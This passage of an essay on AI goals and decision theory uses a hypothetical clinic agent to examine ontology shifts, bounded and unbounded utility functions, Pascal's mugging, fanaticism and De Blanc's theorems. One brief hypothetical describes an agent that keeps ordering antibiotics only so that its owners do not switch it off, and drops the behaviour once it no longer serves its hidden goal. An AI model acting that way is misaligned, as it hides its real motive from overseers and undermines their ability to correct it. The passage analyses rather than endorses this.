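Stating the goal in terms of fundamental physics might not spare designers such translations, because physical theory may change again. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, also rejects the view behind this approach, that a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. Under this view, which he calls reductive utility, an agent that valued lives would need a function that could identify them in any arrangement of particles.

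Demski prefers a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values directly to events, such as the survival of the five patients. It needs no complete description of the world, and tables have the same standing as quarks. The values only have to fit together. For any events A and B,

V(A) = P(B | A) × V(A and B) + P(not B | A) × V(A and not B)

Let A be the arrival of the antibiotics and B the existence of a trillion other lives. The agent can value A without defining a life in terms of particles. But after the discovery, it needs to know how to value A and B together. If it once thought B had a probability of one in a million, its old value for A barely constrains how it should value the two together, and all four wordings satisfy the equation.

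A reviewer of Demski's post argues that the framework is at best a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't explain what language the agent uses to form propositions or how observations change their values. The reviewer adds that one can address the ontology problem without giving up utility functions. One option is to define the utility function over patients and clinics and treat physics as a more detailed account of how they behave. Discovering quarks would then change the agent's predictions but not its goal.

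This option still needs a rule for recognising patients in a finer model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that, by default, an agent go on valuing something that turns out to consist of something else. For example, people who value warmth should still value it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The default rests on intuition, since an agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent. It gives less guidance when an old category turns out to cover several kinds of thing. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, which the article compares to people deciding how far chimpanzees count as persons. The clinic agent must make a similar decision if the trillion distant lives belong to creatures quite unlike the patients, and its background could be a trillion or zero.

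Most of this dispute is about what valued things consist of. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 thesis from the University of Tartu, treats the subject as a family of problems and puts changes in the level of detail in a separate category. The clinic agent mainly learns that the world is larger, which is a change in extent. It could know what a life is down to the particles and still not know whether it cares about lives outside its region.

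A theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) about when concepts translate leaves the same gap. It concerns two agents that make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variable accounts for all the dependence between the observations. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever that is, if and only if each observation alone determines the first agent's variable. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know it, one chunk tells you nothing more about another. Such variables don't always exist, but the theorem allows for small errors.

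The two agents could also be one agent before and after a discovery, as long as its predictions about the chosen observations stay the same. Whether a patient is alive may roughly qualify as a variable of this kind, since either a nurse's chart or a heart monitor reveals it. The number of lives in the world doesn't qualify if the observations come from separate regions, because neither region reveals the total. The theorem may therefore guarantee that the concept of a life carries over into the larger model without determining which lives the agent adds up.

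### When the agent has learned its goal

If designers train a goal into an agent instead of writing it down, the examples may fail to settle what it refers to. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) contains a definition that makes this precise. Suppose two ontologies each describe any course of events by a list of numbers. A linear ontology translation is a linear function that always turns the second list into the first. Let the old list contain only the number of lives, n, and let the new one contain the lives in the region, r, and the lives elsewhere, e. As long as e is zero in every training example, n = r, n = r + e and n = r + 1000e are all exact translations. More examples of the same kind can't separate them, although they give wildly different totals after the discovery. (Which of them training tends to favour is a separate question.)

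A learned goal can also lose its meaning when the agent reorganises its own representations. According to Arbital, this will probably happen well before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent will find more efficient ways to represent familiar things. Suppose the part of the clinic agent that evaluates outcomes reads the number of lives from one internal variable and the value of the electricity from another. After the discovery, the agent starts to store the number of lives in thousands, so five patients register as 0.005, while the electricity still registers as 0.01. This would make no difference if the agent valued only lives. Because it also values electricity, it stops ordering the antibiotics, as if each life had become a thousand times less important.

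A commenter on Arbital's page suspects that the problem arises only in examples where someone writes the definition by hand, and that whatever process taught the agent what a word refers to can teach it again under a new theory. This is plausible for an agent that keeps learning what its goal refers to, but less so if the evaluating part has stopped learning while the world model still learns. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different neural networks converge on similar internal representations. This makes drastic reorganisation less likely, but similar representations needn't use the same variables or units.

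### Bounding the difference the agent makes

Some people propose bounding the difference an agent makes, measured from some baseline, rather than the total. The agent could use the function from the earlier pairwise comparisons, g(d) = d/(|d| + K), where d is the difference. This keeps the value of any gain below 1. If K is one million, saving the five patients is worth about 5 × 10^(−6), however large the world is. This is far more than the electricity's value of 10^(−9), so the agent no longer lets the patients die to save power.

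Such an agent can prefer a riskier total with a lower average, as the earlier case of the distant region showed. It can also choose an option that is worse by any reasonable standard. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) argues that caution about one's own difference leads agents to violate stochastic dominance. Suppose a million lives are going well nearby, and a distant region is equally likely to contain no lives or another million. One programme adds a million lives in either case. A second adds 2.1 million if the region is empty and 100,000 if it isn't. The second is better overall, because it gives an even chance of 2.1 or 3.1 million lives in total, compared with two or three million under the first. But the agent scores each programme by its difference from doing nothing, which gives the first an expected score of 0.5 and the second 0.38, so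 it picks the first.

Greaves and colleagues also find that agents of this kind can undermine their shared goal. Suppose the agents of two clinics can each either add a million lives for certain or bet on the same coin toss. A bet by the first agent adds three million lives if the coin lands heads, and a bet by the second adds three million if it lands tails. Each agent prefers the sure million, which scores 0.5 against 0.375 for the bet. Together they add two million lives, but they would have added three million for certain if both had bet.

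The choice of baseline can also reverse a decision. Suppose an epidemic will kill three million people if the agent does nothing. One treatment will certainly save one million, and another has an even chance of saving all three million or nobody. If the baseline is doing nothing, the sure treatment scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 0.375, so the agent chooses the sure treatment. If the baseline is a world without the epidemic, the sure treatment is a loss of two million people and scores −0.667. The gamble is then an even chance of losing nobody or three million and scores −0.375, so the agent chooses it instead.

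An agent could drop the baseline and compare its options directly with each other. With g, this led to a circle of preferences among three programmes, and no other bounded function avoids it. Take any two positive gains a and b and three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P adds | 0 | a | a + b |
| Q adds | a | a + b | 0 |
| R adds | a + b | 0 | a |

Compared with P, Q is better by a in one state, better by b in another, and worse by a + b in the third. The same is true of R compared with Q, and of P compared with R. If gains cancel equal losses, as they must for the agent's preference not to depend on which option comes first, then its preferences form a cycle whenever g(a) + g(b) differs from g(a + b). If g is increasing and the two are always equal, g is a straight line and therefore unbounded.

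Economists study similar comparisons in regret theory, where the value of an option depends on what the alternative would have yielded. For one class of regret preferences, *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) proves that the preferences are transitive (free of cycles) only if the function has a particular form. Bikhchandani and Segal claimed in 2011 that any regret-based preference that is complete, transitive, monotonic and continuous is expected utility. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, dispute a proposition behind that claim, but the three-state argument doesn't rely on it. An agent can make its pairwise comparisons consistent by bounding each total before it subtracts, but this is the original bounded function of the total, which depends on the background.

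The forum post *Better difference-making views* describes several possible repairs. One is to stop treating inaction as the default and perhaps use every option as a baseline. In most versions of this repair, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Another repair is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compare them rank by rank. In the distant-region case, doing nothing leaves either one or two million lives. After sorting, the first programme gains a million lives at each rank and the second gains 1.1 million, so the agent now picks the second, as it should.

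Pairwise comparisons can still be circular after sorting. Suppose three options each have three equally likely totals, in millions: 0, 10 or 20 for the first, 1, 11 or 18 for the second, and 2, 9 or 19 for the third. The agent prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Measuring every option against a fixed baseline removes these circles but makes the agent's choice depend on the background again. An agent that knows how many other lives there are prefers a sure million to an even chance of three million, because the sure million scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. Suppose instead that it thinks any number of other lives up to a trillion is equally likely, whether or not the gamble succeeds. After sorting, the gamble raises the total by 1.5 million at almost every rank and scores about 0.6, so the agent gambles.

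## A larger world that the agent might affect

So far, the clinic agent could not affect the trillion newly discovered lives. Suppose instead that the larger world contains people it could help or harm, or has room for new lives it could help create. The size of the world then affects the agent's choices through what it can do there, as well as through the shape of its utility function. The agent again values the total number of lives going well.

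### Displacement

As with the delivery van, an agent with a linear function gives up the antibiotics only for a better use of the same resources. When a larger project needs the same money or hour of computing, the agent drops the order if the project would add more than five lives on average.

The more a project could achieve, the smaller the chance of success it needs to be worth attempting. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how much colonising the Virgo Supercluster might achieve. He assumes that this group of galaxies, which includes ours, contains 10^13 stars. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology might build computers around each star that carry out 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. On these figures, about 10^38 potential human lives are lost for every century that colonisation is delayed, or roughly 10^29 a second. He also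 gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that computers could host human lives. If each star supported only ten billion biological people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and more than 10^13 potential lives would be lost for each second of delay.

These numbers matter to an agent only if the lives are worth living, each life counts in full however many others exist, and it makes no difference when they are lived. The linear agent meets the last two conditions. If it believes that 10^23 lives depend on humanity's survival, it will let the five patients die to fund any project that reduces the risk of extinction by more than 5 × 10^(−23).

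Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care more about reducing existential risk than about developing technology as fast as possible, even though delay loses potential lives. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we could realistically change the date of colonisation by only years or decades, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a change in the risk of about 3 × 10^(−17) matters more than a second of delay, so even an act that gains 10^29 lives can be outweighed, as an act that saves five can.

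The result is different for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom calculates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. That is a disaster on the scale of poverty or disease, so preventing it would not take priority over everything else. Preventing extinction could take priority if some of these people might live to enjoy the resources of the supercluster, and he thinks the chance of this is at least 1 per cent. But that depends largely on whether extra years and greater mental powers keep adding to a person's good at the same rate.

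After displacement, an agent may keep doing the same thing for a different reason. A linear agent devoted to preventing extinction might go on ordering antibiotics because its owners would switch it off if patients died. It would stop once the orders no longer helped prevent extinction. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar shift in reasons for people who pursue infinite rewards. They might still avoid smoking, but mainly to live long enough for someone to discover how to give them infinite value, and only slightly to avoid the misery of lung cancer.

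### A one-in-a-trillion chance

Displacement seems stranger when the larger project will almost certainly fail. Suppose the agent can either save the five patients or fund a project with a one-in-a-trillion (10^(−12)) chance of adding 10^30 lives. The project adds 10^18 lives on average, so the linear agent funds it instead of saving the patients.

The stakes are not far-fetched by the standards of this literature. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes a later estimate of Bostrom's that a future civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives in digital form. Even if this has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would add 10^30 lives on average. (Bostrom puts the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, but his figures imply the larger number.)

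For an agent with u(x) = x/(x + K), where K is one million, adding n lives to a background of B raises utility by nK/((B + K)(B + n + K)). As n grows without limit, this approaches K/(B + K), the whole remaining distance to the ceiling. A chance p of an unlimited gain is therefore worth the same as n certain lives when

p × K/(B + K) = nK/((B + K)(B + n + K)), so that n = p(B + K)/(1 − p) ≈ p(B + K).

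In all the worlds considered here, 10^30 lives are practically an unlimited gain. The project is worth about two millionths of a life saved for certain when the background is one million lives, one life when it is a trillion, and ten when it is ten trillion. The agent therefore saves the patients in the first two worlds and lets them die in the third. Its choice changes when the background is about five trillion lives.

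In a large world, the agent therefore values an unlimited gain about as much as a linear agent would value one more world of the same size. If designers gave the agent a bounded utility function to stop it from chasing tiny chances of huge gains, that protection would weaken as the known world grew, even though the bound stayed the same.

An agent with v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/K) is still protected, because the background cancels here as it did in the earlier gambles. It values the project at pK lives, or one millionth of a life, whatever the background.

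### Threats to the lives that already exist

Now suppose there is one chance in a trillion that some catastrophe will end every life, including any the agent has added. The agent can either remove this threat or save some patients. In a world of a trillion lives, removing the threat saves one life on average, so the linear agent does so only if it could otherwise save fewer than one patient.

The agent with u is already close to its ceiling in that world. Losing everything would cost it almost a full unit of utility, while adding any number of lives would gain it less than a millionth. Removing the threat is worth n certain lives, where

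n = pB(B + K)/(K − p(B + K)).

This comes to about a million. If the probability of the catastrophe rises to one in a million, the denominator is no longer positive, and the agent would rather remove the threat than add any number of lives. With v, once the background passes about 28 million, the distance left to the ceiling is so small that no number of added lives outweighs removing the threat, even if the probability of the catastrophe is one in a trillion.

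The table gives the number of certain lives that each prospect is worth.

| Function and prospect | B is one million | B is a trillion | B is ten trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 10^(−12) chance of 10^30 more lives | 10^18 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Linear: removing a 10^(−12) threat to all lives | 10^(−6) | 1 | 10 |
| u: the same chance | 2 × 10^(−6) | 1 | 10 |
| u: removing the same threat | 2 × 10^(−6) | a million | a hundred million |
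| v: the same chance | 10^(−6) | 10^(−6) | 10^(−6) |
| v: removing the same threat | 1.7 × 10^(−6) | more than any number | more than any number |

The linear agent prioritizes removing the threat over the five patients only when the background exceeds five trillion lives. The agent with u does so above about 2.2 billion lives, and the agent with v above about 15 million. Of the three functions, v protects best against long shots but worst against overreacting to threats.

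Tarsney argues that most real cases of this kind involve a small change in a middling probability. Voters, for example, choose between an hour of television, which they will enjoy whoever wins, and a tiny increase in their candidate's chance of winning. Money for preventing extinction likewise slightly changes a probability that is neither zero nor one. Someone with a bounded utility function who thinks humanity will probably survive and flourish may prefer even a tiny cut in extinction risk to saving a life for certain. This is because the saved life would most likely add to a world whose utility was already near the upper bound.

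These results depend on near certainty about the size of the world. Suppose the agent again assigns a one-in-a-million chance that the news is false and only a million lives exist. Almost all of the expected value of extra lives then comes from that possibility. Removing the threat in the world of a trillion is worth about four lives under u and about three under v, so both agents save the five patients. Doubt also restores protection against the long shot. In a world of ten trillion, the agent with u lets the patients die only if it puts the chance of the news being false below about 4 × 10^(−14).

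### Pascal's mugging

Other people could exploit an agent that responds to tiny probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later developed it. In the version in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a man in the street demands five dollars and threatens to harm people if he doesn't get it. If he threatens a vast number of people, the potential harm may outweigh the money however little the victim believes him. If the victim still refuses, the man can name a larger number, and some number will be large enough as long as the probability the victim assigns to the threat falls more slowly than the number rises. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God, but the mugger needs only finite stakes.

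Suppose someone tells the clinic agent to hand over the money for the antibiotics or 10^30 future lives will never exist. If the agent gives this threat a probability of 10^(−12), the linear version pays. The agent might object that some other unlikely being could punish it for paying. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* makes a similar reply to Pascal's wager, that for every possible action there could be a god who rewards it infinitely. The post adds that this doesn't quite refute unbounded utility functions. With finite stakes, opposite possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match almost exactly, and the demand is presumably some evidence for one of them. If 10^30 lives are at stake, a probability difference of 10^(−29) amounts to ten expected lives, twice the number the agent could save with the antibiotics.

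The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a leverage penalty, which lowers a claim's probability in proportion to the number of people someone could affect if it were true. The chance that anyone will have power over 10^n people is roughly one in 10^n. The threat to 10^30 lives therefore has a probability of about 10^(−30) and an expected loss of about one life. Naming a larger number doesn't help the mugger, and the linear agent keeps the antibiotics.

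The penalty also applies to true claims. If the agent really could help a trillion people, it would need evidence a trillion times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, just to reach even odds. It would need still stronger evidence to accept that its work could affect the 10^23 people in Bostrom's lower estimate.

A bound on utility also stops the mugger from raising the stakes without limit, but it leaves the agent vulnerable in other ways. For example, an egoist with a bounded function who has lived for a very long time may be unsure how many happy years he has had. If he has had few, a mugger's offer of many more would be worth a great deal to him, so he may accept it because of that unlikely possibility.

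A mugger can also threaten lives that already exist. Suppose the world contains a trillion lives, and he says he will end them all unless the agent gives him the antibiotics, a threat to which the agent assigns a probability of 10^(−12). The linear agent refuses, because giving in would save one life on average, while the antibiotics save five. The agent with u hands them over if it is sure of the size of its world, and would sacrifice almost a million patients if he asked. Before it learned of the larger world, it would have given up at most two millionths of a life to avert the same threat at the same probability. The leverage penalty doesn't change the agent's choice, because it assigns a probability of about 10^(−12) to having power over a trillion people, and the agent already uses that probability.

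### Recklessness, timidity or circular preferences

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem with long shots extends well beyond expected utility theory. In their opening example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

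You can accept every trade and end up with almost no chance of winning anything, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. A reckless theory would give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite good. You can refuse one of the trades, which makes you timid. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes your preferences intransitive.

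The proof starts with any certain good. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the good always makes up for a slight drop in probability, however "slight" is defined. Repeating this trade a finite number of times can lower the probability from one to any positive value. If preferences are transitive, the final prospect is better than the certain good, which is recklessness. The argument doesn't assume that anyone maximises expected utility, so changing the decision theory can't avoid timidity, recklessness and intransitive preferences all at once.

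Suppose the devil offers the clinic agent additional lives on the same terms, starting with one life for certain. The linear agent accepts every trade. In a world of a million lives, the agent with u accepts ten trades and stops with a 99 per cent chance of ten billion lives. In a world of a trillion, it accepts fifteen and stops with a 98.5 per cent chance of 10^15 lives. The agent with v stops after seven trades in either world. Each refusal looks reasonable, since the agent already has a very good chance of a very large gain.

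Timidity looks worse when the original gain is unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a one-in-ten chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000, but has a 1 per cent chance of failing when triggered, in which case it saves 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. When triggered, each machine is almost certain to save ten times as many people as the one before, and its worst result is only one fewer life saved. After a thousand improvements, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives when it works and none when it fails. On a timid theory, this machine might be no better than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10 to 9.9 per cent. In that case, either at least one of the changes did not make the machine better, or "better than" is not transitive.

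Doubt about one's own values can also make one reckless again. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides their confidence among several theories of value, each with its own utility function. Suppose this person maximises expected utility and always prefers an option that is at least as good according to every theory and better according to at least one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with positive weights. If one of those functions is unbounded, the sum is normally unbounded too, however small that function's weight.

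The clinic agent would be in this position if it were unsure whether its goal was linear or bounded. Suppose it maximises u(x) + 10^(−30) × x. In a world of a million lives, saving the five patients is worth 1.25 × 10^(−6), and a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^30 lives is worth only 1.5 × 10^(−12). In a world of a trillion lives, saving the patients is worth 5 × 10^(−18) and the same chance is worth about 10^(−12), so the agent takes the chance. The linear term determines this choice only in the larger world, where the bounded term is nearly flat. The agent could avoid this by acting only on the theory it considers most likely, as some philosophers recommend, but it would then have to give up the assumptions behind Harsanyi's theorem.

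### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that we should choose a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over a certain but modest one. He begins with a choice between two charities. A donation of 2,000 dollars to the first pays for bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and a donation to it has a tiny chance of making it possible to create infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's principle of fanaticism also applies to finite payoffs that are large enough.

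Most people find it absurd to fund the research. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with one chance in 100 of a false match as on evidence with one chance in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results weaken the intuition against fanaticism but don't show that it is mistaken. Treating a 1 per cent chance as zero is an error that costs people money, but nobody has shown the same about ignoring one chance in a trillion.

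Wilkinson's other arguments, which include the Egyptology objection and a dilemma, concern the problems with rejecting fanaticism. For the dilemma, suppose that at some tiny probability, no prize, however large, is better than a certain benefit of a given size. If a large enough prize at that probability is still better than a smaller certain benefit, then the ranking depends on the size of the stakes, which violates Scale Independence. Both u and v violate it in this way. In a world of a million lives, the agent prefers a one-in-a-million chance of an unlimited number of lives to saving one patient for certain, but not to saving five.

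If a tiny chance of a prize, however large, is never better than even the smallest certain benefit, Wilkinson shows that there must be two probabilities between that tiny chance and certainty, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even the smallest prize at the higher one. An imperceptible change in probability would then matter more than any change in the size of the prize.

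The dilemma is a much bigger problem for people who ignore small probabilities than for agents with a bounded utility function. Wilkinson assumes that every life adds the same amount of value, and he thinks this amount should determine how we treat risk at every scale. An agent with u has preferences that depend on a fixed scale, K, so it has no reason to expect its choices to stay the same when the stakes grow fivefold.

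### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A linear agent could avoid long shots by treating any probability below a threshold as zero. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that this has a principled basis, because some probabilities are so small that they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory. The post describes its definition of "small enough" as still somewhat arbitrary.

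Whether a risk falls below the threshold can also depend on how it is described, according to the EA Forum. For example, a fire with a one in a million chance of starting on any given day has about a one in 2,700 chance of starting within a year. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the agent would ignore the daily risk but insure against the annual one. Beckstead and Thomas add that if the agent describes the possibilities in enough detail, every outcome may fall below the threshold, leaving the agent with nothing to compare.

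They suggest a better rule, called tail discounting. The agent sets aside the best and worst results of each option, up to a fixed probability at each end, and compares the averages of the rest. It uses the extremes only to break ties. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the linear clinic agent would ignore the one-in-a-trillion chance and save its patients. But it would still give up any certain benefit for a large enough prize with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000. It would also rank a chance of creating 10^80 lives no higher than a chance of creating one life if the first probability were just below the threshold and the second just above it.

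Wilkinson also answers two defences of ignoring small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argues that real agents have limited precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes of zero probability must allow some margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the margin would need its own margin, and that an agent could repeat this step until it could ignore anything. Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value is worthwhile only over many repetitions, while each of us has one short life. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that even very unlikely gambles eventually succeed if enough people take them. This reply works only if the gambles are independent. Donations to the positronium research are not, because the research can succeed only if the universe has the right structure, which is the same for every donor.

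Tarsney goes further and argues against any rule that always limits the weight of small changes in probability. Under such a rule, there is some guaranteed improvement and some small probability such that the agent always prefers the improvement to shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is. Ordinary tail discounting doesn't always limit this weight. If the risk of extinction is about one half, the agent gives full weight to reducing it by one in a trillion, because neither survival nor extinction is in the tails.

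A rule that does meet the standard leads to circular preferences. Tarsney's construction works for any number of equally likely states. Here it is for three, with the numbers standing for lives added:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each option adds one life more than the option above it in two states and three fewer in the third. Suppose the agent always prefers one more life in every state to a large gain in only one. It then prefers P1 to P0 because, compared with results of 0, 4 and 4, P1 adds one life in every state, while P0 adds four lives in the first state only. By the same reasoning, it prefers P2 to P1 and P3 to P2. But P3 adds one life fewer than P0 in every state.

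The same construction works with a trillion states, which replaces the one-in-three chance with a tiny one. Each step then adds one life in every state except one, where it removes a trillion. After a trillion steps, the agent has one life fewer for certain. Tarsney notes that such long cycles would be hard for anyone to exploit, but still considers them a serious problem. The argument assumes only that preferences should not form cycles, that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and that any outcome can be improved.

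He does not conclude that we must be fanatics. He has to assume that preferences are transitive and that an agent can rank every pair of options to get even a weak form of fanaticism from the same table, and he is inclined to reject the second assumption. The weak form requires only that an agent sometimes prefer the small shift in probability, and agents with bounded functions satisfy it too. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked. They could begin with a single preference, for P0 over P3, and treat each choice they make as a lasting preference. They could then trade P0 for P1 and P1 for P2, but would refuse to trade P2 for P3. The clinic agent can't do this, because a utility function that gives every option an expected value also ranks every pair.

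## Unbounded utilities and infinite worlds

An agent can rank every pair of options by expected utility only if every option has an expected utility. A bounded utility function guarantees this. The linear agent's function is unbounded, so some of its options may have an infinite expected utility, or none at all. This problem is different from having a small marginal utility. Saving the five patients still adds five lives, but the agent may be unable to tell whether that makes placing the order better than not placing it.

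### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If the first tails comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars. The probability of this is 1/2^n, so the expected winnings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calculates them, are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum has no finite limit. A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any finite fee for a single game, although half of all games pay only two dollars.

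In the eighteenth century, Gabriel Cramer proposed valuing a prize at the square root of the amount won, which makes the game worth about as much as six dollars for certain. But if the prizes were 4^n dollars, their square roots would be 2^n, and the expected utility would again be infinite. According to the encyclopedia article *St. Petersburg paradox*, Karl Menger was the first to point out that for every unbounded utility function, some version of the game has infinite expected utility.

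Suppose the prizes are lives that a project would add to the world. The linear agent would let any number of patients die to start the project. It would also prefer the project to every result the project could have, so if the project had just added a trillion lives, the agent would give them all up to run it again. An agent with the bounded function u values the project as much as adding about 20 lives for certain in a world of a million people, and about 39 in a world of a trillion. With v, the figure is about 20 in either world.

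The problem also affects choices that have nothing to do with coins. A one-in-a-trillion chance of something with infinite expected utility still has infinite expected utility. So if the linear agent gives any nonzero probability to such a project starting regardless of what the agent does, then ordering the antibiotics and not ordering them both have infinite expected utility. Relative expectation theory, which compares options case by case, can still rank ordering them above not ordering them, because the order adds five lives however the coin lands.

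Case-by-case comparison can also fail. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe two lottery tickets whose values depend on each other. Ticket A is worth 1 life with probability 1/8, 2 lives with probability 7/32, 4 lives with probability 21/128, and so on, with each later probability three quarters of the one before. If A is worth 1, ticket B is worth 2. Otherwise, a second draw makes B worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. Whatever A turns out to be worth, B is worth more on average, so the holder of A should pay a little to exchange it for B. But the probabilities are symmetrical, so by the same reasoning the holder of B should pay to change back, which leaves the agent with its original ticket after paying twice.

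### De Blanc's theorems

An agent can have this problem without believing in any such lottery. Some theoretical models of AI, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, use a universal prior, which gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. Each extra bit of program length typically halves the probability, but a slightly longer program can describe a much larger world. Suppose one program describes a world in which an order for antibiotics leads to 10 extra lives. Replacing 10 with 10^10, and then with 10^(10^10), takes only a few more symbols each time. If each change adds ten bits, each world is 1,024 times less probable than the one before. When the lives in each world are multiplied by that world's probability relative to the first, the three worlds contribute 10 lives, about ten million lives, and a number of lives with almost ten billion digits.

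De Blanc proved a general result of this kind in 2007, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. The environment is an unknown function that turns each input, a whole number, into an output, also a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and knows their outputs. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its past results. These probabilities never fall below some positive bound that a computer could calculate from a program's position in a list of all programs.
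- The agent's utility depends on the output. The absolute value of this utility is always at least as large as some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

It follows that every input the agent hasn't tried has an undefined expected utility.

The proof considers the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for an untried input. As j grows, these record outputs exceed any given computable function infinitely often. If they didn't, someone could write a program that calculated an upper limit on its own output and then returned a larger number, which is impossible. For each record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that reproduces all the agent's past results but gives the untried input an output with a utility at least as large as the record. A computable rule turns the record-holding program into this hypothesis, so the inverse of the hypothesis's probability can't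 exceed a certain computable function. Because the records exceed that function infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses contribute at least 1, or at most −1, to the expected utility, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

More evidence doesn't make an unbounded function's expected utilities converge, because the construction works with any finite set of past results. A bounded function always has a finite expected utility, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

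A commenter on AI researcher Paul Christiano's forum post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* sketches a shorter argument. A program can pick a utility at random with St Petersburg probabilities, then search through the possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. A universal prior must give this program positive probability, which is enough to make the expected utility infinite.

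The 2007 theorem concerns a single choice, while De Blanc's 2009 paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers an agent that repeatedly acts and receives perceptions. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc assumes that, for any number, there is some finite run of perceptions from which a computer could work out that the total utility will exceed that number. Under these assumptions, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) has infinite or undefined expected utility. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

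The environments in this proof produce a sequence of perceptions with very high utility whatever the agent does, so the agent could ignore them if it compared its options case by case, as the linear agent ignores a finite background. But the prior also includes programs that produce the sequence only if the agent orders the antibiotics, and others that produce it only if the agent doesn't. Each group contributes infinitely many terms of size at least 1 to the comparison, with opposite signs, so the comparison doesn't give an answer either.

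De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. The first is to drop the assumption that utility depends on perceptions. He calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. The second is to use a utility function that no computer could calculate. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded, but sequences with higher utility become improbable fast enough to keep expected utility finite. The third is to consider fewer environments. The fourth, which he thinks may be the simplest, is to use a bounded utility function.

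The 2009 theorem doesn't cover the clinic agent, because the agent values lives rather than perceptions. The 2007 theorem covers it if the agent's hypotheses are rules that turn each possible order into a number of lives, and the agent learns that number afterwards. If the agent's utility is linear in lives and it gives suitable probabilities to every computable rule of this kind, the expected utility of next week's order is undefined.

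### A series of bets that always loses

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described a series of bets that an agent with an unbounded utility function would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the terms in pounds. Here they are in units of utility, for a fair coin tossed until it lands tails:

| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins |
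|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first toss is heads | 3 if the first toss is tails |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 12 if it is on toss 2 |
| 3 | 12 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 32 if it is on toss 3 |
| 4 | 32 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 80 if it is on toss 4 |

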